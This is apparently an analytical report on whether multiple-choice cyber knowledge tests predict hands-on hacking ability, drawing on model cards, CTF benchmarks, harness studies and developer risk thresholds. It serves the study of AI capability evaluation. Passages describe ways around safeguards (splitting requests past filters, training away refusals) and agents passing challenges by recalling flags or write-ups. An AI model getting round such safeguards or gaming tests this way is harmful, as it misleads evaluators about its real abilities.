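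These reversals may be due to chance. For a score of around 40% on 40 challenges, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, and Grok 4.1's four-point deficit amounts to fewer than two challenges. The rise from 79% to 84% on WMDP-Cyber is much less likely to be chance, because the margin on 1,987 questions is less than two points. So Grok 4.1 was better than Grok 4 at answering the questions but showed no visible gain on Cybench.

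The settings also changed from card to card. xAI names Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, as the harness for the first three models but not for the last two. Grok 4.1's score of 39% isn't a whole number of challenges out of 40, so xAI must have averaged several runs or left some challenges out. xAI gave Grok Code Fast 1 tools during its tests because it expected them to raise the model's scores, but the model still came last on the questions.

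### When the hands-on test is an exploitation task

For its later models the company, now called SpaceXAI, reports results on exploitation tasks. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 on both kinds of test, by very different amounts:

- WMDP-Cyber: from 83.2% to 90.1%
- CyberGym, on known flaws in open-source software: from 79.0% to 79.7%
- CVE-Bench, on known flaws in web applications: from 35.2% to 39.8%

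The CyberGym gain is too small to trust. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% on the same benchmark, 1.4 points higher than the later card does. That discrepancy is twice the reported gain from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. By the earlier figure, Grok 4.6 would be slightly worse than Grok 4.5.

Other companies' scores, which SpaceXAI takes from the developers' own reports, changed as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is at 73.7% in the earlier card and 81.8% in the later one, which moves it from well behind Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to ahead of both. Refusals or a different harness could explain the increase. The same three leading models have ranked in two different orders on one hands-on test, and a question set could match at most one of those orders.

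WMDP-Cyber scores don't follow release dates closely either. Grok 4.5 is a later model than Grok 4.20 but scored about eight points lower on the questions, a gap too large to put down to chance. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5 as having enhanced cybersecurity capabilities, and the model's CyberGym score was close to the best in the comparison. Grok 4.20's card doesn't include a CyberGym score, so it's unclear whether the older model was worse at hands-on work. If it was, this would be another case where the two tests rank models in opposite orders.

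### Did the two kinds of score rise together?

We can also compare the tests by how scores on each changed as models improved. The security company Irregular runs its own private hacking tests on leading models. According to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and the sharp rise came in the second half of 2025. Scores on OpenAI's own CTF tests rose even faster, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

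| Date | WMDP-Cyber | Best Cybench score | OpenAI's CTF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 51.8% (GPT-4) | 10% | – |
| August 2025 | 79% (Grok 4) | – | 27% (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | 84% (Grok 4.1) | 82% | 76% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |

On this evidence, most of the rise in question scores came before the sharp rise in CTF scores. WMDP-Cyber scores rose five points between August and November 2025, which gave no sign of a sudden change in hacking ability. But the question scores are for xAI's models and the CTF scores are for OpenAI's, and xAI's own Cybench score fell slightly over those months. OpenAI's models might also have jumped on question sets, but OpenAI published no such scores.

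The contrast also depends on how one measures progress. From early 2024 to November 2025, the WMDP-Cyber score rose by 32 points and the best Cybench score by 72. But the starting score limits how many points a model can gain, and one that already gets 79% of the questions right can't gain 50. Over the same period, the share of wrong answers on WMDP-Cyber fell from 48% to 16%, a third of its earlier level, and the share of unsolved Cybench challenges fell from 90% to 18%, a fifth. Measured by failures, the two scores improved at more similar rates.

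The Cybench figures also have problems. Developers ran some of the tests on only a subset of the challenges, and some older scores were adjusted downward because the models may have seen the solutions in training. Results on Irregular's private challenges are some evidence that the rise was real, since success on the hardest ones stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better harnesses and training data as well as better reasoning, so part of the increase came from the software around the models. Multiple-choice questions answered without tools would not measure that part.

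A model can score high on questions but only middling on hands-on tasks, as the later Grok models did. Grok 4.20 scored 91% on WMDP-Cyber in April 2026 but 53% on Cybench, where another company's model had reached 82% five months earlier. Differences in harness and number of attempts may explain some of that gap, but xAI itself judged that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the frontier on Cybench.

### The case that all benchmarks measure much the same thing

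However, models that are better at one demanding task tend to be better at most others, because more computing power, better data and better training improve performance generally. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) makes a version of this argument. It compared AI safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores correlate highly with general capability. If hacking ability also depends mainly on general ability, a question set should rank models about as well as a CTF set does and cost much less to run.

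The Grok results give this argument some support, though not in a way that flatters WMDP-Cyber. xAI also tested the five models on WMDP's chemistry and biology questions, which have nothing to do with hacking:

| Model | Cybench | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 53% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 43% | 79% | 83% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 39% | 84% | 84% | 87% |
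| Grok 4 Fast | 30.0% | 81.4% | 77.5% | 85.2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 22.5% | 62.1% | 52.7% | 72.0% |
| Rank correlation with Cybench | – | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The models' ranking on the biology questions was closer to their ranking on hacking than their ranking on the cyber questions was. With five models, the differences between 0.70, 0.90 and 0.97 mean little, because they depend on where Grok 4 ranks. But the table does show that a correlation of 0.7 between WMDP-Cyber and Cybench is no evidence that the cyber questions measure knowledge that hackers need. WMDP's biology questions did at least as well, presumably because generally stronger models score higher on both sets. However, the five models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a separate test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, have a rank correlation of only 0.3 with Cybench.

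WMDP-Cyber seems to measure more than general ability. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI trained mainly on code, scored nine points higher on the cyber questions than on the chemistry questions, while Grok 4 scored four points lower. Many of the cyber questions involve reading code, so this is what one would expect if they also measure a more specific skill. SpaceXAI also reports that WMDP-Cyber rose by 6.9 points from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, while WMDP-Bio fell by 0.9 and WMDP-Chem by 2.0. The hands-on tests rose too, both CVE-Bench and an internal test of fixing security flaws in code, which went from 49.4% to 58.7%. This comparison covers only two models, but it's the best evidence in these cards that WMDP-Cyber has something to do with cybersecurity in particular.

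### Why the ranking fails among similar models

Both sides can be right, because two tests may agree well across all models but hardly at all among the leading ones. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It happens when the things being compared are so similar that the cause shared by both scores affects them less than other factors do.

Suppose each model has a general ability g. Its score on a question set is g + u, and its score on a hands-on test is g + v. Here u and v stand for everything peculiar to one test, such as lucky guesses, a few familiar facts or skill with a terminal. If u and v are independent of g and of each other, and vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is

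Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Say that u and v have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then the correlation depends on how much the models differ in general ability:

- All models, where g has a standard deviation of 10 points: 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8
- Leading models only, where it has a standard deviation of 2 points: 4 / (4 + 25) = 0.14

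If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that both tests put two randomly chosen models in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π. For the same two tests, that comes to about 80% for two models from the whole group and 54% for two leading models, close to the 50% expected if the tests were unrelated.

The five Grok models show a similar pattern. Their correlation of 0.7 comes from the two extremes, Grok 4.20 and Grok Code Fast 1, which both tests easily separate. Among the other three, the correlation is −0.5. Three models are too few to establish the true correlation, but a high correlation across a mixed group doesn't show that the two tests rank the models in the middle the same way. The four CAIBench models score even closer together on questions, with two points separating the best from the worst on CyberMetric.

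Saturation makes the problem worse because real differences between models take up fewer points near the top of the scale. Grok 4.20 scored 91% on WMDP-Cyber and Grok 4.6 scored 90.1%, a difference within the margin of error, so their order on the questions doesn't indicate which is the better hacker. Hands-on tests have the same limitation once several models solve nearly every challenge.

Restricted range explains why the rankings diverge but not which test to believe. The hands-on part, v, includes both luck and any hacking skill that general ability doesn't account for. Testers could separate the two by running the leading models through a second, similar set of challenges. If the order changed, the hands-on differences would be mostly luck, and the question set would have missed nothing important. If the order held but the question set ranked the models differently, the questions would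 be missing a real difference in skill. CAIBench comes closest to such a check, with Base and Cybench, but a correlation of 0.63 across four models isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

A convincing answer would require testing many more models, all with the same harness and number of attempts. With 30 models, chance alone would scatter the correlation by about 0.19 around zero, compared with 0.58 for the current sample. Many of the models would have to be close to the frontier, because adding weak ones would raise the correlation without making the question set any better at distinguishing the leaders. Until someone runs that comparison, a WMDP-Cyber score is good enough to distinguish a model like Grok Code Fast 1 from one like Grok 4.20, but not to determine which of two leading models is better at hacking.

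## Why can a model know the answer and still fail the exploit?

Picking the right technique from a list is only a small part of an attack. The model also has to notice the weakness without a hint, fit the technique to the target, write working code and recover when the code fails. Models from 2024 had trouble with each of these steps. The best models of 2026 solve most standard CTF challenges, and when they still fail, it is often because they haven't understood the target.

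### The steps from weakness to flag

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple challenge called puffin as a worked example. The player gets a compiled program and the address of a server that runs it. The program reserves 32 bytes for input but writes up to 48. It prints the flag only if a neighbouring variable, which starts at zero, is no longer zero.

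| Step | In puffin | Question with options | Question without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the weakness | Decompile the program (turn it back into readable code) and see that 48 bytes don't fit into 32 | Partly | Partly |
| Recall the technique | Remember that extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory | Yes, by picking it out | Yes |
| Fit it to the case | Work out how long the input must be to reach the variable | Rarely | Yes, in one attempt |
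| Write and run code | Connect to the server and send the input | No | No |
| Read the result | See from the reply that the variable is still zero | No | No |
| Revise | Try a longer input, or reread the code | No | No |
| Submit | Find the flag in the output and hand it in | No | No |

Most multiple-choice questions, like the RSA example, state the weakness and include a correct option that already fits the case. WMDP-Cyber's code-reading questions are closer to real work, but the model still knows from the question that there is something to look for. Written questions cannot test the last four steps, because the model gets no reply to learn from.

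### The same questions with and without options

Ji and colleagues built a question set, CTFKnow, that separates picking out a technique from producing it. They collected more than 10,000 write-ups, players' explanations of how they solved a challenge, from five years of capture-the-flag (CTF) contests. They kept 1,084 that were detailed, contained no images and described the challenge. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of technical knowledge from each write-up and turned them into questions, and a DeepSeek model removed the faulty ones, leaving 1,996 knowledge points.

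CTFKnow tests each point twice, once as a multiple-choice question with four options and once as an open-ended question, with little changed except "which of the below" to "what". An open-ended answer counts as correct only if it would have the same effect as the reference answer without further changes. The five models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between the two formats is still useful.

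| | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 83.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3-70b | 86.5% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 81.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79.2% | 72.2% | 30.4% |
| Five student CTF players (sample of questions) | 63.3% | 51.1% | 32.7% |

Luck explains little of GPT-4o's 37-point drop, since the guessing correction accounts for only four points. Ruling out wrong options doesn't explain it either. If GPT-4o could answer 50.7% of the questions in either format, it would need to get 75% of the rest right to reach 87.8% with options. Guessing blindly would give it 25%, and ruling out two options every time before guessing would give it 50%. So on many questions, the options must have contained something the model recognised but couldn't produce by itself.

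The options may also have given some answers away. The only question the paper prints in full describes a server that reports only whether a command succeeded, and asks which command would reveal whether a folder contains files starting with "f". The option marked correct is the longest of the four. It isn't fully right, because it counts the matching files and looks for a 1 in the count, so it would report failure if there were two. Ji and colleagues checked 323 of the questions by hand and found slight inaccuracies in only two, which looks low given this example. A flawed reference answer does more harm when there are no options, because the marker has to compare a free answer with it.

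GPT-4 Turbo marked the models' free answers, including its own. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B re-marked GPT-4 Turbo's answers, the score rose from 51.9% to 55.3%, so there is no sign that GPT-4 Turbo favoured itself. The students also lost about half their score without options. This suggests that much of the drop comes from the format, because people as well as models find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one.

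The format also changed which model looked better. With answer options, Llama-3-70b was ahead of GPT-4 Turbo by 13 questions out of 1,996, well within the margin of error, but without them it was 15 points behind. Removing the options changed the ranking of the five models tested as much as switching from WMDP-Cyber's questions to Cybench's hacking tasks did for the five Grok models. The rank correlation was 0.7 in both cases, though five models are too few to establish much.

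### From a right answer to a flag

Models did worse still on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models solved at most 30% of even the simpler challenges. That is below all five scores without options, though only just below Mixtral's. The comparison is loose because those studies used different challenges. In Ji and colleagues' own test, GPT-4 ran in an older harness and solved 39 of the 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF, which come from the picoCTF contest.

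The logs of the earlier studies are more informative than the percentages because they show how attempts failed. Many failed because the model's script needed a software library that wasn't installed, and the model couldn't fix the installation errors. In other attempts, everything was installed and the model wrote a complete script but couldn't debug it. On a challenge called Mini RSA, the model worked out that it had to factor the modulus, which would have earned it full marks on a multiple-choice question about the challenge. But instead of looking the number up in an online database of known factors, it tried one factoring algorithm after another until time ran out.

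*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examines 200 failed attempts by five systems. Some failed because the agent lacked a tool or a piece of knowledge. For example, one agent named the right attack on a database but had neither the usual tool for it nor the documentation. Others failed because of poor planning, which installing the missing tools would not fix. Agents committed to one line of attack before looking around, or completed individual stages but lost track of their findings between them.

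### How small errors add up

A long attack can fail even if the model is good at every step. If an attack needs n steps, each step works with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of success is pⁿ. For 30 steps:

- 95% reliability per step: 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%
- 99% reliability per step: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

The same formula can be used to calculate per-step reliability from the overall success rate. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range in three of ten attempts, which corresponds to 96.3% reliability per step. The newer version finished in six of ten, which corresponds to 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step doubled the success rate, while a two-point gain on WMDP-Cyber would barely exceed the margin of error.

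This model is too pessimistic, because it treats every mistake as final. On a running system, a failed command usually returns an error message, and the model can try something else. Let r be the share of its failed steps that a model notices and repairs. Its effective reliability per step is then p + (1 − p)r. For a model with 95% reliability:

- It repairs half of its failures: 97.5% per step, 47% over 30 steps
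- It repairs four-fifths: 99% per step, 74% over 30 steps
- It gets two chances at each repair, and four-fifths work each time: 99.8% per step, 94% over 30 steps

So of two models with the same first-try reliability, one could succeed 21% of the time and the other 94%. A question set can't distinguish them because it records only the first try.

Successful attacks involve a lot of repair. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes an agent whose early commands failed, first because of a syntax error and then because it lacked permission. The agent succeeded after it rewrote its approach. Even fully successful runs often included several versions of the same action.

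The repair formula is too optimistic because it assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of working. A model that has misread the program will probably repeat the mistake in its next exploit. If a quarter of the challenges in a set depend on something the model doesn't understand, it can't solve more than 75% of them, however many times it retries. Some mistakes, such as crashing the target, also can't be undone.

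In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) saw agents fail to repair their mistakes. They tested ten mid-priced models on ten challenges, each on a full virtual machine, and gave credit for every milestone on the way to the flag. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35% of the milestones. Most models could use the security tools well enough but had trouble combining observations from several steps and abandoning plans that weren't working. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, of a maximum of 60, and then tended to get lost. Some repeated the same failing command or started over. Few saved intermediate results, even though the machine would have kept them.

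### The same model in a different harness

If a model fails because it lacks a library or a readable error message, its tester can supply them. Ji and colleagues did this with CTFAgent, a harness they designed to address the failures in the logs. It has a better decompiler, lets the model exchange messages with a server line by line, and gives hints when the model misuses a tool. It also searches the CTFKnow knowledge points and shows the model the closest matches, first when the model reads the code and again when it proposes an exploit.

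On InterCode-CTF, CTFAgent raised the number of solved challenges from 39 to 73 of 100. CTFAgent supplied knowledge as well as tools, so the gain of 34 doesn't measure how many challenges the model had failed because of poor execution. Ji and colleagues also tested versions with only the knowledge or only the tools, and counted the challenges in which the model identified the right weakness, whether or not it got the flag.

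| Harness | Weakness identified | Solved | Solved, as a share of those identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original InterCode harness | 48 | 39 | 81% |
| CTFAgent without knowledge search | 76 | 59 | 78% |
| CTFAgent without improved tools | 69 | 61 | 88% |
| Full CTFAgent | 82 | 73 | 89% |

Adding either the missing knowledge or the missing tools alone let the model solve about 20 more challenges, so the two gaps limited it about equally. In the original harness, the model failed 61 challenges. It never identified the weakness in 52 of them, and it identified the weakness but couldn't exploit it in only nine.

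The improved tools seem to have helped mainly with identifying weaknesses, although Ji and colleagues conclude that they helped mainly with exploitation. Without the tools, the full version identified 13 fewer weaknesses; without the knowledge search, it identified six fewer. That makes sense, since a better decompiler produces code that is easier to understand. The knowledge search also helped the model turn an identified weakness into a flag, perhaps because it returned examples of working inputs. Understanding and execution are therefore hard to separate, even in an experiment designed around that distinction.

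The gains were smaller in absolute terms on harder challenges. CTFAgent solved 18 of 200 challenges from New York University's CSAW contest, compared with eight reported in an earlier study. It failed many of the others because it gave up. After its first approach failed, it sometimes named the next weakness to try but, instead of trying it, wrote about topics such as the significance of CTF competitions.

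More recent work on harnesses comes mostly from ordinary programming, where newer models show the same effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair problems, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A poor connection between the harness and the test can affect scores even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also reports that the best harness for one model may not be the best for another, so testers can't remove the problem by giving every model the same harness.

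*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) runs one model in several harnesses on the same hacking challenges and argues that combining the harnesses works best. A combination can outperform the best single harness only if the harnesses fail on different challenges. If they do, failure in any one harness is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Stronger models may depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey, collects published results on software repair in which GPT-4o scores between 23.2% and 38.8% across harnesses, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the second range mixes two models and scores have less room to spread near the top of a scale. *Cochise* (2026), a paper about a harness for authorised attacks on networks, raises the possibility that future models will do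 for themselves what a harness does now, which would make work on harnesses only temporarily useful.

### What does a bigger budget buy?

A model needs time to repair its mistakes, and longer attempts cost more. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran current models on 39 Cybench challenges, three times each, using a harness that offered little more than a command line and Python. They limited each attempt to $2.10, then rescored the finished attempts, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

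| Model | Solved for up to $0.80 | Solved with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The extra $1.30 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by almost 19 points and raised GPT-5.5's by less than three, since GPT-5.5 had already solved nearly everything. Kassianik and colleagues say that the money typically paid for longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover from false starts. DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per attempt, against 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving challenges after 800 calls. Persistence can evidently make up for a lower success rate per step, as the repair formula predicts.

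A larger token budget doesn't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger budget brought one model only a negligible gain on Cybench, even though the model was still working when it hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. A larger budget helps a model that can recover from a dead end, but a model that keeps repeating the same steps will use the extra tokens to repeat them again.

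### Training on tasks with checkable results

Developers can also directly train a model to recover from mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. A simple version weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and two of ten attempts capture the flag, the average is 0.2, so each success gets a weight of 0.8 and each failure −0.2. A successful attempt may include a wrong turn and the recovery from it, in which case training reinforces the recovery too.

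Imitating a stronger model teaches this less reliably. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains a model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, and points out that the stronger model's demonstrations don't cover some of the situations the trained model gets into through its own mistakes. It therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model practises from situations it has created itself and is rewarded mainly for verified administrator access.

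This kind of training needs a large supply of tasks that a program can mark. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) generates them from 50 families of cryptographic puzzles, with random numbers and a random flag in each puzzle so that memorising flags doesn't help. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from Xiaomi, uses tens of thousands of confirmed flaws in real software, taken from a public bug-finding project. As in CyberGym, the model is given a description of a flaw and must construct an input that triggers it.

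Checking that an input triggered the right flaw is difficult because large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, this check rejects correct inputs when the patch is incomplete, and an unrelated change between the two versions can also make the result wrong. In training, such errors count failed attempts as successes or successful ones as failures. In testing, they make a CyberGym score slightly too high or too low, which is another reason to distrust differences of a point or two.

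None of these tasks requires the model to answer questions about security. Training on them could therefore raise hands-on scores while leaving question scores almost unchanged. This is one possible explanation for why CTF scores rose much faster than WMDP-Cyber scores in late 2025.

### Has the gap closed?

On standard CTF challenges, the gap between knowing the answer and carrying out the exploit has nearly closed for the best models. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of Cybench with ordinary tools, a higher percentage than GPT-4o scored on CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from live contests that models now reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges in cryptography, web security and binary exploitation. It credits harnesses that let a model run tools, read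 errors and recover from a wrong first guess. An agent the team built solved 20 challenges from a beginners' contest in under ten minutes. The paper's evidence comes partly from three interviews and the team's own experience as players, but it agrees with the benchmark scores.

Some of the remaining low scores are due to refusals, not lack of ability. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%, then scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account. Other things may have changed between the two runs, but a model that gains 78 points this way certainly had the skill before.

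Some high scores don't demonstrate hacking. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyse. The model's output described the challenge as well known and gave the correct flag anyway. In another run, the agent found a published write-up that contained the flag. Both runs count as solved, even though a CTF challenge tests knowledge rather than hacking when the model remembers the flag.

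The clearest evidence on what still goes wrong comes from *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering challenges in a single harness. It scored eight stages of each attempt, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. A program checked the mechanical stages, and a language model judged whether the agent had understood the code. On hard challenges, the agents typically recovered the program's structure but failed to work out what it did. More budget, persistence or reasoning effort rescued few of these attempts. Some models could recite picoCTF flags from a challenge's description alone, but models still solved most of the same challenges after these were renamed or reworded, so memory doesn't explain most of the successes.

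Reverse engineering was also the category in which Ji and colleagues' models did best when given answer options, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 91%. The two studies used different models, but the contrast shows that a question set misses part of the skill even when execution is no longer the problem. Questions test what a model knows about programs in general, whereas an attacker has to understand a particular program that nobody has written a question about.

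No one has yet tested current models on the same material in all three ways: CTFKnow's questions with options, the same questions without them, and the original challenges in a good harness. That would show how much of the old gap remains and where it lies. If today's models still scored 30 points lower without the options but solved most of the challenges anyway, they would be making up for weak recall through trial and error, and question scores would understate their hacking ability.

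## Do the two kinds of test lead to different risk conclusions?

Question sets and hands-on tests can lead to different conclusions about risk, and when they do, developers usually rely on the hands-on tests. Amazon's reports on its Nova models are the clearest example, because Amazon ran both kinds of test and drew a conclusion from the difference between them.

### Nova Premier: better answers, no more flags

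In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) compared Nova Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro. They used public question sets on topics such as types of vulnerability and secure coding, and a pool of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Nova Premier clearly did better on the questions but showed no consistent improvement on the challenges. They concluded that its greater knowledge "did not translate" into a greater capacity for real attacks, and that the model was safe to release.

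The result shows that a model can improve on questions without improving on CTF challenges. It's weaker evidence that Nova Premier was no better at hacking, partly because 40 challenges are too few to rule out a real improvement. If the old model had a 10% chance of solving each challenge and the new one had a 20% chance, the new model would still fail to beat the old one's score about 13% of the time.

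The test may also have underestimated the model's ability. Krishna and colleagues counted an item as solved only if the model got it right in a single response. That is fair for a question but not for hacking, which usually takes many rounds of trial and error. However, the report also describes Nova Premier issuing several commands in a row on one challenge, so "a single response" may mean a single attempt, which is less restrictive but still gives the model no second chance.

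Krishna and colleagues describe six attempts in detail:

| Challenge | What Nova Premier got right | How the attempt ended |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed program | Identified the compression tool and unpacked the file | Solved |
| Unsafe loading of Python data | Saw how to get around the restrictions | A content filter blocked the final input |
| Memory flaw in a Rust program | Recognised the flaw and the type of exploit needed | No working exploit |
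| Incomplete RSA key | Planned how to rebuild the key | Did not carry out the arithmetic |
| Unreliable checksum server | Chose the right mathematical method | Did not finish the search |
| Forged authentication code | Understood the attack and its constraints | Did not produce the forgery |

The filter explains one of the five failures. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training probably caused the other four, and that on the cryptographic puzzles the model held back rather than lacked the technical knowledge. But they describe no refusal in those attempts, and a model that couldn't do the arithmetic would have stopped at the same point. One test would be to give the model the same calculation as an ordinary mathematics problem, with no mention of hacking. If it still failed, safety training would be an unlikely explanation.

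Each explanation also weakens the case for the other. If safety training stopped Nova Premier from finishing attacks it could have carried out, its extra knowledge may well have made it a better hacker without the test showing it. If the extra knowledge didn't make it a better hacker, the failures are evidence that it lacked the ability, and only weak evidence about how well the safety training works.

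Amazon's security staff also tested Nova Premier by hand. They tried to get its help in writing malware that would escape detection, and asked it to find serious flaws, since fixed, in old versions of open-source projects. They judged that the model met Amazon's safety requirements, and credited its refusals and the content filters that activated when the conversation turned to advanced evasion techniques. Their judgment is evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the model could have helped without them.

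METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed Amazon's separate tests on automated AI research. It noticed that filters had been active in some of them and recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards off. Krishna and colleagues do not report repeating the cyber tests this way.

### Nova 2.0 Lite: gains on the easy challenges

In their later report on Nova 2.0 Lite, Krishna and colleagues also found a small hands-on improvement. The model scored over 85% on two question sets, CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET, about level with or slightly above Amazon's earlier flagship models. On Cybench it gained 7.5% over Nova 1.0 Pro, which is three of the 40 challenges if the figure means percentage points. The gain came in guided mode, which splits each challenge into a series of shorter questions, and mostly on challenges rated easy or very easy.

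Nova 2.0 Lite recovered stolen data from a recording of network traffic, but only after a person had guided it through the analysis. On a challenge involving a badly handled text string, it found the flaw and mapped the relevant memory correctly, which would have earned it credit on a set of knowledge questions, but it never turned that analysis into a working exploit.

Krishna and colleagues again describe failures as signs of safety. They conclude that the model's abilities "naturally align" with legitimate education and defence, because the model could often analyse a flaw but not exploit it. In one failed reverse-engineering challenge, the model gave the size of a stored value as 4 bytes instead of 8, an ordinary mistake that a slightly better model wouldn't make.

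The human-led tests were more realistic than those for Nova Premier. The testers connected the model to practice networks from the training company Hack The Box. These included Windows and Linux machines, industrial systems and private challenges with no published solutions. A separate agent tried to write malware that could get past modern defences. Krishna and colleagues report a marginal improvement but don't give the number of testers or tasks behind it, so it's hard to know how large an improvement the tests could have missed.

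They also define Amazon's threshold in terms of non-experts, but their conclusion that the model stays below it is about "moderately skilled" attackers. These groups could benefit by different amounts, because a beginner may gain a lot from advice that a trained person doesn't need.

The two kinds of test did not lead to opposite decisions in either report. Amazon did not set a danger threshold for scores on the knowledge questions, so Nova Premier's better answers alone could not have stopped a release. The two kinds of test gave different results on whether Nova Premier was more capable than its predecessor, and Amazon gave more weight to the hacking challenges.

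### Missing ability, refusals and filters

A failed attack can have at least three causes, and they support different conclusions about risk.

| Why the attempt failed | What it shows | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacked the ability | It couldn't complete the attack in that harness | A better harness, more attempts or further training |
| The model refused | Its safety training worked on that request | A reworded request, or training that removes refusals |
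| A filter blocked the output | The surrounding service caught the request | Splitting the request up, or running the model without the filter |

Low ability is more reassuring than refusals or filters, because an attacker can't get help that the model is unable to give. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the safety training behind refusals changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying abilities intact. Further training on harmful examples can undo the safety training. A filter, which is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs, can work well when the developer runs the service, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can leave it out.

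A low score can therefore reflect either limited ability or safeguards that hide greater ability. Suppose two models each solve 12% of a set of challenges. The first never refuses and can only solve 12%. The second can solve 60%, but its safeguards block four of every five attacks that would have succeeded. If someone removes the safeguards, the second model's score rises to 60%, while the first model's stays at 12%. GPT-5.6 Sol resembled the second model, because most of its ability showed up on Cybench only after OpenAI verified the testers' account.

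Developers need to test a model both with its safeguards on and with them off. The first test shows what an ordinary user can get from the service, and the second comes closer to what the model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before adding any safeguards, again after adding them, and a third time as close to release as possible. The last test matters because training after the first one can make the model more capable. For an open-weight model, the score without safeguards should count most, because the developer can't take the model back if someone removes the safeguards.

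### What other developers base their decisions on

Few of the major developers seem to rely on cyber question sets. Frontier Model Forum lists its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, along with public benchmarks they have cited:

| Developer | Cyber threshold, in brief | Cyber benchmarks cited |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Cybench; CyberMetric, CTIBench and SECURE (question sets) |
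| Anthropic | Significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Cybench, CyberGym |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | None specific to cybersecurity |
| Meta | Automatically breaks into a well-protected corporate network, or finds and exploits critical new flaws before defenders can fix them | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | Gives less skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | SecBench (question set) |
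| OpenAI ("High" level) | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | CVE-Bench |

Amazon is the only company that cites more than one question set. However, the list is incomplete. It omits WMDP-Cyber, which Meta used to assess its Code World Model, and an appendix to the same report shows that Google has also run cyber knowledge tests. A company may also run a test without publishing it, or publish a score that doesn't affect its decision.

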